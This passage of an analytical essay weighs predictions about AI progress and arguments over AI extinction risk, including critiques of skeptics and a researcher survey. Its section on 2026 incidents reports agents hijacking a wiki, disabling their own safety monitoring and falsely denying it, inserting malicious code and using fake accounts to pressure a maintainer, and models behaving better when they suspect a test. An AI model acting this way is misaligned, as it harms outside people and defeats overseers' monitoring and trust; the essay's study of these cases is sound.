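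Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September 2025 it was writing far less than that across the industry. That autumn he said the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with.

These failures, like the failed predictions of limits, involved inferring too much from one ability. Hinton concluded from how machines read images that they would soon take over a profession, and Marcus concluded from how they multiplied numbers that they would not get much further.

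### Updating and retreating

Both sides have narrowed their claims after a prediction failed, which is often the right response. Someone who thought that networks would never prove a major theorem, and now thinks only that they will never run a hospital, has learned something. But if a person responds to every failure by making a smaller claim with the same confidence, no result can ever count against them.

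A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a skeptic is 90% sure that neural networks have a limit that will keep them from AGI. If the limit exists, the skeptic would give them only a one in three chance of proving a famous theorem. If it doesn't exist, the skeptic would regard the proof as certain. The odds in favor of the limit are 9 to 1 before the proof. Afterwards they are

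9 × ⅓ to 1, or 3 to 1

so the skeptic should now be 75% sure. A second surprise of the same size brings this down to 50%, and a third to 25%. It is consistent to go on believing in a limit after the first proof, and even after the second, but not to remain 90% sure.

A skeptic who expected the success should lose less confidence. Someone who was 90% sure of the limit, and had said beforehand that a limited machine would still have, say, a 90% chance of proving theorems, should now be 89% sure of the limit. Marcus's 2024 statement that verifiable methods would do especially well in mathematics matters because, without a dated statement, anyone can claim afterwards to have expected whatever happened.

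When someone narrows a claim, one can ask whether they admit that the old one was wrong, whether their confidence has fallen, and what the new claim still rules out. Chollet does well on all three. When o3 solved his puzzles, he said that people needed to revise their expectations. He also said in advance that he would concede AGI had arrived once nobody could invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Under this standard, a single odd gap could let him deny for years that AGI had arrived. But if AI solves each new version of his test in less time than the last, he and everyone else can see that it is catching up with people.

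Marcus has a mixed record. He granted in October that OpenAI's system might be a step toward AGI, and his list of five tasks for 2029 is still testable. But his claim about hybrids now rules out almost nothing, because he counts any system that writes and runs code as a hybrid. He could make the claim testable again by naming a task that a language model that cannot run code will fail at in 2028.

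Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Admitting that he spoke too broadly is an honest correction, but keeping the direction without a date leaves a prediction that can never fail. Amodei did something similar when he narrowed his forecast from the world's code to his own company's. People who expect a lot from AI would immediately criticize a skeptic who made either change.

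After the Riemann proof, De Toffoli and Duede offered a new definition under which a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, so Alpöge's code isn't one. But the standard is much older than the result it excludes. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colors are enough for any map, and three years later the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that a proof must be something people can survey. Someone who has held this view since then is not dodging the Riemann result, and Landymore reports that mathematicians also want proofs to teach them something. The definition would be a retreat only if someone who had predicted that AI would never settle the Riemann hypothesis now used it to say that the prediction had come true.

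## The claim that AI risk is wholly unfounded

Skeptics of AI risk have no forecasting record to check, because only human extinction could disprove their prediction that AI will never cause it. By contrast, a prediction that AI will never solve a certain kind of puzzle may be disproved within a year. Without such a record, we have to judge risk skeptics by their reasons, which differ a great deal. Some think the danger is real but smaller than the warnings suggest, while others think no sensible person could believe in it.

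### Three links

The case for concern is a short chain:

1. People build very capable AI systems.
2. Some of these systems pursue goals their makers did not intend.
3. People fail to stop them before the damage is permanent.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI helps build stronger versions of itself before people understand it, and a system with the wrong goals then limits our chances of containing it. Self-improvement would produce stronger systems sooner, but the argument holds equally well if human engineers do all the building.

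The probability of the whole chain is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

where p₂ is the chance of the second link if the first holds, and p₃ is the chance of the third if the first two hold. Anyone who puts P near zero must be nearly certain that at least one link fails. The table shows how certain.

| Probability of the whole chain | Each link, if all three are equally likely | Third link, if the first two are 50% each |
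|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 20% |
| 1% | 22% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% | 0.04% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 0.0004% |

Someone who gives each of the first two links a 50% chance can put the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 only if they are 99.96% sure that people would stop the systems in time. Likewise, someone who is 95% sure of catastrophe must give the links an average probability above 98%.

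Skeptics can also doubt every link only moderately, without being sure about any, and still get a very low total by multiplying the probabilities. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, complaining that people who fear AI build a chain of abstract reasoning by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Long arguments deserve that suspicion, but this one has only three links, and they are connected. Suppose a skeptic gives each link 10%, for a total of 0.1%, and bases the last 10% on how easily people can switch off today's systems. The third link matters only if the first has held, so the systems would be far more capable than today's. If the skeptic gives people no better than an even chance of stopping those systems, the total rises to at least 0.5%.

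Some people distrust abstract arguments so much that they won't assign a probability to AI risk. That position is defensible, but it is different from assigning a probability near zero, so it doesn't justify calling the fear baseless.

The chain also leaves out some dangers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists people using AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, which could happen even if every system did exactly what its user wanted. Skeptics can also object to the size of the harm. Humans are numerous, adaptable and spread over nearly the whole planet, so even a hostile AI might find it hard to kill all of them. This is a good reason to think extinction less likely than a permanent loss of control, but it gives little reason to doubt the loss of control itself, which the main survey of researchers counted as a similarly bad outcome.

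### A small risk, and more urgent ones

The mildest skeptics accept all three links but assign them probabilities that multiply to a small number. The superforecasters, with their median of 0.38%, are an example. Skeptics of this kind think other people's probabilities are too high, but they needn't think those people are fools.

Other skeptics mostly object to the order of priorities. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard formula for risk:

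R = H × E × V

H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable the exposed things are. Benthall grants that the exposure is enormous, since it includes every human life from some point in the next decade until the sun burns out. But he thinks people who warn about AI have never said what the hazard is, because "AI" is too vague a word to name one. He also thinks much more mundane losses are far more likely.

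Benthall is right that the hazard is vague, and van Erven objected to the survey of AI researchers on similar grounds. But vagueness makes an estimate uncertain without making it low. Benthall's formula can also support concern about AI. If a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people has a probability of 0.1%, its expected death toll is eight million, which is more than that of a mundane harm certain to kill 100,000.

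A better case for putting present harms first is that people can see and measure them and find out whether a remedy works. Someone who believes there is a 5% chance that AI causes extinction could still choose to spend a career fixing faulty medical software. This position doesn't reject any step in the argument for AI risk, so Marcus can hold it and still be alarmed about badly supervised agents.

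### Normal technology

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, who had accused deep learning researchers of overconfidence in 2022. It offers the most detailed alternative to the fear of superintelligence. The essay describes present AI, predicts its foreseeable future and recommends how to treat it. Narayanan and Kapoor also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject both hopeful and fearful views that treat AI as something like a separate species.

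Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that AI's effects will take time, because an invention has to become a useful product and then people and organizations have to change how they work to use it. They call this last step diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, a better language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. In slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation, and warns that tests of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

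Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, roughly the second link, the most speculative of the risks they discuss, but their case rests more on the other two. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, Oliviahelens summarizes them as holding that people and organizations will keep control and that superintelligence, as usually conceived, is incoherent. If AI's effects arrive over decades, people can notice failures and correct them, which makes the third link much less likely.

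So far the evidence on diffusion supports their view. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and even Todd sees no large effect yet on GDP or employment.

But slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems even though Hugging Face had not bought them. AI companies also use their newest models themselves, often before anyone else can, and most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems increasingly private. Slow adoption by other businesses doesn't limit this internal use.

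*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) answers some misreadings of the pair's essay. Interest in that essay had surged after people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought strange. If one product update can change people's minds about the whole trajectory of AI, they asked, how good was those people's earlier evidence? They could fairly ask the same about the mathematical results of 2026, which are inventions and show little about diffusion.

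A view that fits both disappointing and astonishing models must be testable in some other way. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this difficulty in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they remark that contradictory worldviews can each look like a tautology to the people who hold them. Their essay did make testable predictions. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The forum version of *AI is Not Normal Technology* counts some predictions on these two subjects as already falsified. On forecasting, that seems premature. AI systems were level with superforecasters in July 2026, and the prediction fails only when they are clearly ahead, though that would take little further improvement.

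Their views have become less sweeping. In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* they wrote that the discussion of AGI "has lost touch with reality", called the effort to align it with human interests fanciful, and added, "We won't waste your time arguing with these claims." Three years later they argued their case at length, and are now expanding it into a book due in 2027.

### Doubts about the first link

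In October 2026, Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician who works on black holes, called fears of extinction widely exaggerated and predictions that AGI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. His argument in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman 2026) is less sweeping than the title sounds. It concerns the first link, since he doubts that AI can keep improving itself without people or invent new concepts and theories.

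Klainerman distinguishes several achievements that people call self-improvement. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, but inside a framework that people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software, tests the changes, and sometimes becomes better at making further changes. AlphaEvolve proposes improvements to algorithms, including some used to train the language model it runs on. He thinks none of these comes close to self-sustaining acceleration.

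He compares the task to making life in a laboratory. After seventy years of work, chemists have produced many of the components, but reactions that work alone can fail together. In one experiment, adding another compound sharply reduced the yield of the molecules the chemists wanted. He also argues that training improves performance on a goal people supply, whereas the great scientific discoveries changed the framework itself. He asks, "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?", meaning that no series of small, measured improvements leads from one to the other.

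The comparison with chemistry is a reason to expect difficulty but not impossibility, since life did arise without a chemist. Evolution also partly answers Klainerman's question about gradients, because it selected animals only for leaving descendants and still produced a species that discovered general relativity. He might not accept this, because he doubts that physical processes can fully explain the mind, but that is a philosophical dispute on which practitioners have no special authority.

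A larger problem with the claim is that the argument for AI risk requires only very capable systems, not ones that improve themselves unaided or have Einstein's originality. Klainerman himself expects machines that "will increasingly outperform us" at tasks that people treat as measures of intelligence. He also says that failures of control matter even without malice, and that such dangers don't require a machine with ambitions of its own. In his view, the fear that a superintelligence might escape human control comes from the ambition to build one. He wants companies to drop that ambition and build tools for science and medicine, as do many of the people who fear extinction.

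Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, denies the same link more bluntly. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he says that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI.

Pinker argues that intelligence isn't a quantity one can simply increase. He regards any intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that his argument relies only on that sense. Newer models improve at translating, writing sonnets and forecasting politics all at once, often without specific training in each. He also recalls that in 2022 Pinker guessed larger models would still fail at tasks such as adding one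 trophy to two, which GPT-4 did easily.

Alexander chose these quotations to win an argument, but that prediction did fail. Pinker's point about observation is stronger. No mind, however clever, can work out how a new virus behaves without experiments, which take time. The need for experiments would slow a dangerous system down and give people a better chance to stop it.

### LeCun and Jordan

LeCun rejects the fear of extinction outright, yet he accepts the first step in the argument for it, that human-level AI may be built. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports his hope that it could arrive within five to ten years. He denies that such machines will have harmful goals or escape control. He argues that future systems will work toward set objectives with built-in guardrails, which will make them safe by design.

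In an interview published on October 1 (Forlini 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*), Yann LeCun said he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He was equally calm about the agents that attacked Hugging Face. He said they were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" inside test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed", and he called such incidents "totally preventable".

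LeCun went further in Seoul on October 12, calling an AI takeover science fiction and saying that today's systems aren't smart enough to control humanity, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He said that outside mathematics and software, they mostly reproduce what people already know. He added that companies can fine-tune language models to withhold dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He also argued that progress comes gradually in many fields, so no superhuman AI can suddenly appear and dominate us.

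The limits of today's systems don't tell us much about the systems he expects within a decade. The gradual progress he describes would help people react in time, although mathematicians who saw about a third of their most-discussed problems solved in six months may not find it gradual. The comparison with passenger jets depends on safety standards. Jets are safe because investigators have studied crashes for generations and regulators can ground an aircraft. Many people who fear AI would agree that it could be as safe as a jet if companies had to meet such standards, and they are afraid because companies don't have to.

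LeCun's account of the Hugging Face incident also fits the second link better than he suggests. The second link is that systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, and a machine can easily do this while doing exactly what someone asked. Russell warned about this failure, in which people get what they ask for instead of what they want. And if leading companies can't build a secure test environment, as LeCun complains, then the third link is more likely at those companies, even if such accidents are preventable.

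Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at the French research institute Inria, makes a similar point about the incidents. In an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he says that chemical engineers would never let explosions happen just to see how badly things could go. He calls superintelligence a science-fiction term, but when the interviewer suggests he finds the concept absurd, he answers, "Not absurd".

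According to Jordan, Hinton believes that we have figured out how the brain works and can copy it in silicon. On this view, we could then make as many copies as we like and combine what they learn, which would lead to exponential growth and superintelligence. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. He may be right about all of them, but that wouldn't weaken the argument for superintelligence much, because a very capable system doesn't have to resemble a brain.

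### Fiction and ideology

The most sweeping skeptics reject AI risk as a whole rather than disputing a particular step in the argument for it. An essay on the Social Science Research Council's Just Tech site compares warnings of an AI apocalypse with earlier prophecies, and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls extinction by AI a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else.

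Both claims concern why people believe in the danger, which doesn't settle whether it is real. People told stories about flying for thousands of years, and those stories had no bearing on whether anyone could build an airplane. A skeptic of this kind still needs to say which step in the argument for AI risk fails.

### Putting the four questions to risk skeptics

The four questions for telling a narrow departure from a sweeping one give these answers, apart from the last, on independent evidence.

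| Position | Link denied | Accepted findings that must be false | Informed people who must be badly wrong | Mistake attributed to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is real but small | None | None | Few | Setting probabilities too high |
| Present harms come first | None | None | Few | Choosing the wrong priorities |
| AI is a normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Parts of the first and third | None | Those who expect fast, enormous effects | Ignoring how slowly people adopt inventions |
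| Machines won't get that far (Klainerman, Newport) | First | None | Those who expect superintelligence soon | Extrapolating from solved problems |
| Extinction fears are absurd (LeCun) | Second and third | None | More than half of the surveyed researchers | Poor engineering sense, paranoia |
| The subject is fiction or ideology | None in particular | None | Everyone who takes it seriously | Self-deception |

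The third column is the same all the way down because no experiment has established that AI will cause extinction. In this respect even the most extreme risk skeptic is better placed than someone who denies that smoking causes cancer. How sweeping a risk skeptic's view is depends on how many people must be wrong and how foolish they must have been. Klainerman notes that I. J. Good, the British mathematician who argued in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, added the condition that it stay controllable. Serious people have seen the problem for sixty years, so the concern is hard to attribute to recent excitement.

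LeCun's entry needs a qualification. He denies the second and third links because he expects engineers to design guardrails, and the disagreement about that specific reason is narrow. If he used it to defend a probability of 1%, few of his colleagues would have to be badly wrong for him to be right. The disagreement becomes sweeping only if he treats the chance as practically zero, which would require him to be nearly certain about the conduct of companies whose engineering he describes as horrible.

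Narayanan and Kapoor do best on the fourth question. Their evidence for slow diffusion is the history of electricity, which predates the dispute and which someone who fears AI can check. Klainerman can cite the failures of laboratory chemistry, which are real but concern a different problem. LeCun can cite aviation, but its safety record supports him only if AI gets comparable rules.

### The incidents of 2026

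Skeptics often say that fears about AI have no empirical basis. A few years ago that was nearly true of the second link, when the evidence came mostly from thought experiments and small laboratory demonstrations.

In September, after the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported another case, in which OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki and run their own message board. OpenAI said it considered this misalignment similar to other instances it had shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It admitted that nobody yet has a clear standard for reporting such cases. By October 16 the company had published 19 of them, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Four days later it described two agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, one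 of which then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

The other main case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, on July 28, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test of hacking ability. Agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute then reviewed 122 runs across seven models. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The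 institute says that no harm resulted.

In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, for which its staff replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when the staff separately asked the model about attacking, its answers often described this as harmful. So ignorance of the harm doesn't explain the attacks well.

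These cases refute the claim that AI systems never do harmful things their makers didn't intend, but they are much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction.

Their conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters, and Jordan says that OpenAI's experiments encouraged the behavior. But METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehavior, lists 24 incidents from public sources, and METR believes most of them happened in real use. Nearly all of those come from documents that Anthropic published about its own models, so the list reflects what companies choose to disclose. No American law requires them to disclose such cases. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two.

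The agents' goals were also small. An agent that attacks a real project while trying to pass a hacking test is pursuing an intended goal by means that nobody intended. The second link, in the form that could lead to extinction, needs a system that keeps pursuing an unintended goal despite people's resistance. None of the published cases shows a system with a lasting plan of its own, and people discovered and stopped the behavior each time, though we could not know about undiscovered cases. Control of a wiki or a software project is also very far from control of the weapons, factories and power supplies that a system would need to endanger humanity.

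How much the incidents should change a skeptic's mind depends on what that skeptic expected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gave the second link a 10% chance before the summer. If the link does hold, early incidents like these were almost sure to appear, say with 95% probability. If engineers will eventually solve the problem, such incidents were still likely while the technology is young, say 60%. The odds go from 1 to 9 to

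(1 × 0.95) to (9 × 0.60), or 0.95 to 5.4

which is a probability of 15%. If the other two links stay the same, the whole chain becomes half again as likely, and a person who started at 0.1% is now at 0.15%. A skeptic who had been confident that nothing of the kind would happen unless the link held, and had given it only a 5% chance, should go from 10% to 68%. People who expected bad engineering to cause trouble, as LeCun and Jordan could say they did, have therefore lost much less of their case than people who thought the whole worry was imaginary.

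Some evidence supports the skeptics. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, published in April, before the summer's incidents, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would undermine research and found no confirmed instance of sabotage. AISI also found in October that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 had. But the newer models more often said they were being tested, and a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would show the same improvement.

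## Explaining away expert opinion as hype, ideology or denial

Anyone who thinks the danger from AI is imaginary, or thinks it is obvious, has to explain why so many AI researchers disagree. People on both sides often give a debunking explanation, which explains why experts believe something without relying on its being true. For example, they say that the experts want money or have picked up the beliefs of the people around them.

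### How skeptics explain the worry

Soon after employees of AI companies began publishing their estimates in September 2026, several critics called the warnings advertising. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx writes in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of rogue agents get companies into the news and impress investors.

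The most careful version of the hype explanation comes from Serazio (2026), a media scholar at Boston College, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, so they need their technology to seem extremely powerful, and warning that it could end civilization has that effect. Serazio doesn't accuse anyone of lying, but he thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the people giving them intend it.

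The investor Marc Andreessen suspects a different commercial motive. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes his claim that pessimists about AI are either "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists". He says the opportunists are chief executives who want regulation because it would protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors.

Other critics blame ideology. According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff argue that talk of a machine takeover distracts from the power a few companies already hold. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) blames researchers' choice of topics on both commercial incentives and "x-risk" (existential risk) ideology. Only 6% of the academic papers it counted, and 4% of the corporate ones, dealt with high-risk uses of AI after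 its release.

Fisher and Severini trace many expectations about AI to people who believed in a coming "Singularity", a point at which technological progress becomes too fast for humans to follow. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, was one of the first to write about it. The survey behind Bostrom's *Superintelligence* may have overrepresented such people. Only 31% of those invited replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run. Muehlhauser similarly suspected that specialists in AI safety had selected themselves.

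### How the worried explain the skepticism

Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) is the fullest catalogue of skepticism about AI risk from the side that believes in the risk. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks catastrophe is nearly certain. He compares people who deny AI risk to people who deny climate change, though he also calls them "otherwise wonderful people".

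Yampolskiy's main explanation is a conflict of interest. He compares AI researchers to tobacco companies, which told the public for years that cigarettes were safe, because the researchers' salaries, shares and reputations depend on nobody restricting their work. He also quotes another researcher's suggestion that superintelligence threatens people's sense of their own worth, which gives them a reason to reject the idea even if it is true. He says many skeptics have never read the main books on the subject, or know only weak versions of the arguments. In his view, expertise in building AI also isn't expertise in making it safe, just as an expert on cement may not know where to put a building's emergency exits.

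According to Fisher and Severini, Hinton once put the disagreement between optimists and pessimists down to mood, and said that his own worry came from being "mildly depressed".

Skeptics say that employees of AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise the value of their shares, while Yampolskiy says that they deny it to avoid regulation that would lower that value. Both motives are plausible, so knowing that a person owns shares in an AI company doesn't tell us whether the shares have led that person to overstate or understate the danger.

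### What a debunking explanation has to show

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne examined this kind of reasoning in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015). He defines a bias as a tendency to get things wrong, so a biased person may still be right. Like Christensen, he doesn't let critics use the disputed view itself as proof that their opponents are biased.

A better way is to find something that usually distorts judgment. Suppose you are at a school music contest and the man next to you insists that Aksel played better than Kirsten. You then learn that he is Aksel's father, which is a good reason to discount his opinion, whoever played better. But if he is also a professional judge who has trained himself not to favor his own students, you should discount it less. Ballantyne therefore asks critics to look for whatever might counteract the bias as well as for the bias itself.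 He thinks those who do this honestly will be able to dismiss their opponents less often than they would like.

Even a real bias in the experts doesn't make the critic a better judge. Lewis gives four reasons why an attempt to debunk experts may fail:

1. **The flaw may cover only one of their advantages.** If the experts have forecast badly, but the critic has no better record, the critic has only drawn level on forecasting. The experts still know more about the subject.
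2. **The critic may have the same flaw.** If ideology distorts professional economists, it probably distorts amateur economists too.
3. **The experts may still be better overall.** A person with a bias and twenty years of study can be more reliable than an unbiased person who has read a few books.
4. **Another group may be better still.** If professional philosophers turn out to be hopeless on consciousness, the next people to consult are outsiders who have thought hard about it. If they also reject the critic's view, the critic is no better off.

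His example shows that even a successful debunking may achieve little. Philosophers who believe in God are much more likely than others to think that free will is impossible if earlier causes determine everything we do. Someone confident that God doesn't exist could therefore set their views aside. But the remaining philosophers would still disagree about free will, so nobody should be extremely confident about it.

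Andreessen does badly on Lewis's second point, since he invests in AI companies and would profit from light regulation. Yampolskiy has a similar problem, because a safety researcher's career depends on there being a danger. Fisher and Severini also find shaky assumptions in both camps. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Theodore Modis criticizes such forecasts and thinks growth always levels off. In 2005 he fitted a curve to American internet use and expected it to settle at about 72%, but it is now around 92%.

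### A survey of what AI researchers know about AI safety

Yampolskiy's claim that skeptics don't know the arguments is one of the few debunking explanations anyone has tried to measure. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students and a group of safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge. He received 111 responses (about 10%). Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

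He asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety.

| Idea | What it means | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | Systems with very different goals tend to want some of the same things, such as staying switched on | 63% | 21% |
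| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

The 21% figure is the most likely to circulate, because the paper's summary gives it as the share of researchers who had "heard of" instrumental convergence. It is actually the share who knew the idea fairly well or well, and roughly another 16% knew a little about it. Even so, most of these researchers had barely encountered a basic concept in the case for worrying about AI.

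But people can know an idea without knowing the term for it. Field also asked about concepts from ordinary machine learning, and 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimization. That is the textbook name for training a model to minimize its average error on examples, which most of them presumably do in their jobs. Similarly, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is a large part of what instrumental convergence means.

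He then asked them to rate their agreement with several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last three columns show each group's average.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
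| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Of the respondents, 43% thought that people overstate the risks and 77% thought that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth thought both. Field sees two broad outlooks in the answers, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an agent that people may not be able to control.

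People who knew the safety concepts were less likely to hold the first outlook. Of those who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15% (only about four people) agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Across all respondents, the strongest correlation between knowing a concept and holding one of these opinions was −0.30, for instrumental convergence and the off switch. Familiarity therefore accounts for about 9% of the variation in that opinion (the square of the correlation). For the statement that researchers should be concerned, the correlations with familiarity were all close to zero. These correlations are weak, although Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong.

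### Two stories that fit the correlation

Familiarity with AI safety arguments could go together with concern about AI risk for two reasons. The arguments may be good, so people who learn them start to worry. Or people who already worry may read about AI safety, while people who think it's nonsense don't. In the second case, skeptics are unfamiliar with the arguments because they are skeptical, so their unfamiliarity doesn't explain their skepticism.

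The safety researchers alone could produce part of the correlation, because they learn these terms at work and mostly took the job out of worry. On the off switch, they averaged about 1.6 points lower than everyone else. Suppose, to choose plausible numbers, that they also scored two points higher on familiarity with instrumental convergence, on a scale from 0 to 4 with a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ) of 1.3. Then a correlation of about −0.16, roughly half the one in the survey, would appear even if familiarity and opinion were unrelated among the other hundred people.

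An experiment can distinguish between the two explanations because the experimenter decides who learns what. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings, one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each reading, and five minutes of reading may be too little to change a researcher's mind.

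A longer lesson did seem to have an effect at the Harvard event where Nate Soares presented his book. Kestin and Soares found that nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject gave a higher probability of catastrophe after the hour, and none gave a lower one. The average rise was 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. For newcomers, this supports the first explanation, at least that evening. But the speaker was an advocate, and no comparison group heard the opposite case.

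The same audience's answers are also some evidence against explaining skepticism by unfamiliarity. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well were no more worried than people who didn't. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate among those who had thought little about the risk was 5%, the same as for all respondents. If ignorance were the main cause of skepticism, their estimates should have been clearly lower. Ignorance probably explains why some researchers dismiss arguments they have never read, but it doesn't explain much of the disagreement.

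### Whether the warnings look like marketing

If the warnings are marketing, people with nothing to sell should be much less worried than people in the industry. Field did not find this. Academics were slightly more inclined than industry researchers to say that the field should be concerned, and slightly less inclined to call the risks overstated, though these differences are small enough to be chance. Academics can also gain from alarm, through grants and book sales, but not through OpenAI's share price.

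Warnings are harder to dismiss as hype when they come from people who resigned. Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, which a company would be unlikely to say in its own marketing. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed with him that many researchers think they are building something that could kill everyone. Drake Thomas, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of survival, and that the fear was real and not "galaxy brained marketing". Zeteo, which collected these statements, asked whether he and his colleagues would do so when Anthropic sells shares to the public. That is a fair question, since promising to give up money requires no sacrifice until the promise is kept. Former employees may also still own shares.

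Resignation is better evidence of sincerity than a promise. Even Marcus, who rejected Coxon's prediction, found Coxon's account of his colleagues' fears plausible. He also defended Coxon against people who had called him an entry-level employee and, without real evidence, a Democratic operative. Those attacks were debunking explanations too, and Marcus objected to them as false or unsupported.

Serazio grants that the warnings can be sincere and still work as marketing, so most of this evidence doesn't count against his account. But then marketing no longer explains why the researchers believe what they say. Burglar alarm companies profit from burglary statistics, but that doesn't make the statistics wrong. His account may still explain why companies tolerate employees who give such warnings in public, or why the press hears so much from them.

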